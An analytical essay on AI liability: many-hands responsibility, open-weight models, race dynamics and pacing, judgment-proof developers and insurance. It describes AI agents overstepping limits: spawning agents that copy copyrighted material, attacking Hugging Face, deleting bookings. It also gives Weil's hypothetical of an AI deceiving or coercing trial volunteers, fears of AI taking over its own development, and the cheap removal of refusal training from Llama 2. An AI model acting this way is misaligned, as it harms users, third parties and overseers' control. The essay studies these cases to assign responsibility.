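On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. A fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the regulators' report, the program was designed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' high-speed programs bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more.

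None of these firms wanted a crash, and each program did roughly what its owner had designed it to do. An automatic rule at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, which stopped the fall in the futures even though no one knew whose fault the crash was. Five years later, American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud, but some economists doubt that his orders made much difference.

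The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. In his view, an official who contributes knowingly and freely is still responsible for doing so, however many others took part.

AI agents can create a similar problem from a single instruction. In an example from *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several more agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The copyright owners can't sue the agents, the user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer sold a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts draw a graph of what caused each step and follow it back to the people whose choices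 shaped the agents' behaviour.

This is harder when the agents belong to different owners. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want companies to keep records detailed enough to measure each party's contribution to a harm. They define the contribution of a party p as

κ(p) = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, had p's decisions been absent)

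A party's responsibility is proportional to κ, but only if a reasonably well-informed person in its position could have foreseen the harm. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions, such as regulators and standards bodies, that could have closed the gap and didn't.

Suppose a clinic's booking system fails whenever 60 or more agents use it at once, and 60 companies each send one agent at the same time. The system would have kept running if any one company had stayed away, so every company has a κ of 1 and they share the responsibility equally. If 100 companies each send an agent instead, removing one still leaves 99, which is enough to cause the failure. Every company then has a κ of 0, and the formula assigns no responsibility to any of them. Porter and colleagues' test avoids this result because each agent is a necessary part of some group of 60, but it doesn't measure how much anyone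 contributed.

With 100 agents, all of the responsibility falls on institutions, which may be right for prevention. Whoever runs the booking system can limit how many agents use it at once far more easily than 100 companies can coordinate their visits. Hu and colleagues also point out that each company does best by spending nothing on tests of how the companies' agents behave together, because everyone benefits from such tests but only the tester pays.

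The operator argument still applies to each agent's owner, who chose what the agent could do, and some owners are careless. Hu and colleagues cite a review in which more than 90 per cent of the most popular add-ons in ClawHub, a marketplace for agents, failed a security check. An owner who installs one of these without looking at it can't blame the complexity of the system. But a victim has to know whose agent did the damage. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving agents identifiers and keeping logs of their activity. Much like number plates, the identifiers would help trace an agent that caused harm, but they wouldn't prevent harm that no single agent caused.

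### Models that nobody can recall

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks. A student retrains a copy to remove the refusals and posts it anonymously, and a criminal then uses it to shut down a hospital's network. The criminal is the most to blame, but the police may not find him. The student may be impossible to identify and couldn't pay for the damage. The developer is easy to find and may be rich, but it can't recall the model.

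Altering a model in this way can be cheap. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The student's alteration would use far less, although criminal law could still apply to him.

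A developer that publishes a model's weights knowingly gives up control of the model. It is fair to hold the developer responsible for what it could have learned beforehand, but not for everything that anyone later does with the model. Its duties before release are therefore unusually important. It should test the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could make, as well as the version it intends to publish. OpenAI did something like this in August 2025 before publishing its gpt-oss models. It trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the copy remained below its High threshold.

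A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of fairly small models. The models' other abilities didn't noticeably suffer, and 10,000 steps of retraining meant to restore the missing knowledge failed to do so. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so someone with the right documents could get round the protection.

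A government can impose duties before release only on developers it can reach. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports American fears that Chinese open-weight models are catching up and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government. Even so, few developers want to prohibit open weights. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that Anthropic did not sign an open letter about open weights in the summer of 2026. Anthropic published its own statement, which warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks but said the company had never advocated a ban.

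### When a rival would have released it anyway

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argue that people usually sort the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, when a system malfunctioned or someone misused it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. For example, AI might help one country find another's nuclear submarines. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has misused anything, but the second country may now fear losing its ability to retaliate, which would give it a reason to fire first in a crisis.

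Competition between developers creates the same kind of risk, since each company's release gives its rivals a reason to hurry. A company might say that it isn't responsible for the harm its model causes, because a rival would have released a similar one anyway. Thompson considered the same excuse from officials and rejected it. An assassin who shoots a man has still killed him, even if a second assassin was about to do the same.

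A developer can argue that because a dangerous model was coming anyway, it did some good by releasing a safer one first. This could justify the release, but only if the rival's model really was coming and was less safe. Often, the rival's model would also have come later. If the rival needed another six months, the first company's release gave criminals access six months sooner and left everyone else six fewer months to prepare. The rival may also be hurrying because of the first company's plans.

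On 28 July 2026, employees of these companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had 1,171 signatures at publication and later gained more. They argue that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for setting the pace of automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of developing new ones.

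The statement does not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows that its signatories, who include Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagree about a good deal. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. OpenAI responded that the world would need to slow down "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

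Six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow down now, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

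Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. A company can't do either alone. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because cartels use such agreements to raise prices. Amodei therefore thinks some kinds of coordination need government support.

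The companies would also need a way to detect cheating. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that arms treaties have limited things other countries can detect, such as missiles and nuclear tests in the atmosphere. From outside, a data centre training a more powerful model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside could tell the difference, but only at companies that let them in.

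The New Indian Express also describes a model, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between a leader and a follower. Depending on the conditions, both sides pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the follower speeds up to overtake it, a case called "Subversion". The follower stops trying to overtake once it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but restricting its supply of chips doesn't solve the problem. By the article's count, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing accident evidence with China.

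Neither government welcomed the proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two countries have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, a small step towards sharing that kind of evidence.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, told OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead" and slow down, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* (2026). He argued that they set the pace of the field, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He thought demanding regulation first would look like blackmail. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, summarizes his view as saying that the companies don't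 need Washington's permission.

Sacks is right that a company can slow itself down without an antitrust waiver. OpenAI had already done so after the Hugging Face break-in, which Sam Altman said had forced the company to pause training, Axios reports. This counts against the claim by OpenAI's Leo Gao, in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". But a company gives up much less by pausing for a few weeks after an accident with its own models than by falling a year or two behind. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to hold back, as Sacks seems to suggest, they might well need the waiver.

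The companies also helped to create the pressure they complain about. In November, Amodei (2026) conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He defends Anthropic's strategy by arguing that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, for instance when job candidates tell competitors they chose Anthropic for its safety work. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's lead also encourages others to race. Since Amodei admits that a company can set a good example from second place, Mowshowitz doesn't think the benefits of leading outweigh this effect. The operator argument seems right on this point. No company can end the race alone, but each chose to enter it and is responsible for how much it speeds up the others.

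### Losses too large to pay

Sacks thinks AI companies already have a selfish reason to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to enormous product-liability claims. He would rather rely on liability than make developers seek approval for their models, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). But the threat of liability works only up to the amount a company can lose. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A "judgment-proof" party can't pay what a court orders it to pay.

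Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets has a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the firm can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is 1 per cent of $10 billion, or $100 million. A precaution that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $5 billion of expected harm and save the firm only $50 million. If the precaution costs $80 million, the firm will skip it. It would make the same choice if the possible loss were only $10 billion, because any loss above that amount falls on other people.

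These figures assume strict liability. Negligence law gives the firm a slightly stronger incentive to take precautions, because a firm that takes the precaution a court would require owes nothing even if disaster strikes. The firm would therefore spend $80 million on the precaution to avoid the entire expected payment of $100 million. It would not spend $150 million, even if the precaution would still prevent $5 billion of expected harm.

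A large listed company has more to lose than this example suggests. A catastrophe could wipe out most of Anthropic's $2 trillion value, so its shareholders have a strong reason to want precautions. Victims couldn't collect that lost value, though, because shares in a ruined company are worth very little. The incentive for caution is weaker at a small developer that will go bankrupt unless its next model succeeds, because its owners have almost nothing left to lose.

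Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he imagines an AI system running a clinical trial that can't recruit enough volunteers honestly. The system deceives or coerces people into taking part, and the drug harms them. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But a more powerful system with the same fault might have caused a loss too large for anyone to insure, and Weil would add punitive damages because the developer took that risk. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but he would drop that requirement in such cases.

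Suppose that releasing a model carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of an uninsurable $1 trillion loss, an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose also that the developer could expect to pay $50 million in compensation for smaller accidents with the same cause. Courts would then add $2 of punitive damages to every $1 of compensation. The courier whose bookings the retailer's agent deleted would receive $400,000 for its loss and $800,000 in punitive damages. Across all the cases, the developer would expect to pay $150 million, which is the full expected harm.

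The most obvious objection is that nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe. If a court put it at 1 in a million, the courier's extra $800,000 would shrink to $8,000, and experts on AI disagree by more than this factor of 100. The US Constitution may also limit these damages. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and it ruled in 2007 that a jury can't punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. The damages Weil proposes would punish the risk to others rather than harm that has already happened, but judges might not accept the distinction.

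His plan also depends on small accidents happening first. If a model behaves well until it is able to do enormous damage, there will be no earlier lawsuit in which to charge its developer for the risk. The plan would also give developers a new reason to hide near misses.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which an insurer could refuse to sell to a company that skips its tests. In November 2025, however, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which drafts forms that many American insurers use, wrote standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. The wording took effect in January 2026.

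Insurers can cope with a large claim, but they are afraid of thousands at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million in a typical year and very rarely more than $130 million. If all the customers use the same AI model, and the 1 per cent is the chance of a fault that hits them all, the insurer will usually pay nothing, but one year in a hundred it will owe $10 billion. The average annual payout is the same, but the bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

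Other insurers chose to cover AI risks. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from faulty chatbots and similar tools. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combined insurance with audits of AI agents. Cover like this could suit the furniture retailer, but a frontier developer needs far more than it can buy. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk, which would pay for 0.03 per cent of a $1 trillion loss. One of the newspaper's sources thought the actual amount was much lower.

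The operator argument is right that being unable to pay for a disaster doesn't make a company less to blame for it. But blaming the company doesn't compensate the victims.

### Which remedy fits which situation

| Remedy | Where it would help most | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing of agents | Finding the careless owner among many | When many careful owners' agents cause harm together |
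| Duties before release | Open-weight models | Developers abroad, and faults that no test reveals |
| Agreements among rivals | Races that every company would like to slow | Hidden cheating, and companies that don't join |
| Compulsory insurance | Losses too big for one company but not for an industry | Losses that no industry could pay |
| Public limits | Risks that remain after everyone has been careful | Where officials can't see violations, or companies write the rules |

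American nuclear power shows how compulsory insurance might work. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute to a pool, bringing the total to around $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a stake in the others' safety. The act also caps what the industry owes, so the public bears the risk of losses above the cap. A pool of similar size for frontier developers would pay the victims of a fairly large accident, but it would leave more than 98 per cent of a $1 trillion loss uncovered.

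Some proposed agreements among rivals would begin with checks on one another's models. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), Elon Musk wants developers to give competitors early access to new models to look for dangers. Competitors have the skill to find faults, but they would also gain by exaggerating them to delay a launch. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry standards body that would test frontier models before release. This would avoid the conflict of interest if the body didn't depend on the companies for money.

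Financial Express' *AI's safety reckoning* (2026) doubts that any voluntary promises will hold, because companies can't be "racers, rule-makers, and referees" at once. By November Amodei was asking for legislation too. His outline would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to stop AI systems from taking over their own development entirely. Such a law would bind companies that refused to join an agreement, at least within one country, and companies wouldn't need to make a deal among themselves that might break antitrust law.

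Sacks suspects that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. One way to check is to see whom a rule would burden. An expensive licence for every developer would hurt newcomers most, while a limit on only the most capable models would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI first.

A limit also has to be enforceable. The exchange could stop the 2010 crash because every order for the futures passed through its computers. No government can monitor AI training that closely. To enforce a speed limit, officials would first need evaluators inside every frontier company, including those that had not volunteered.
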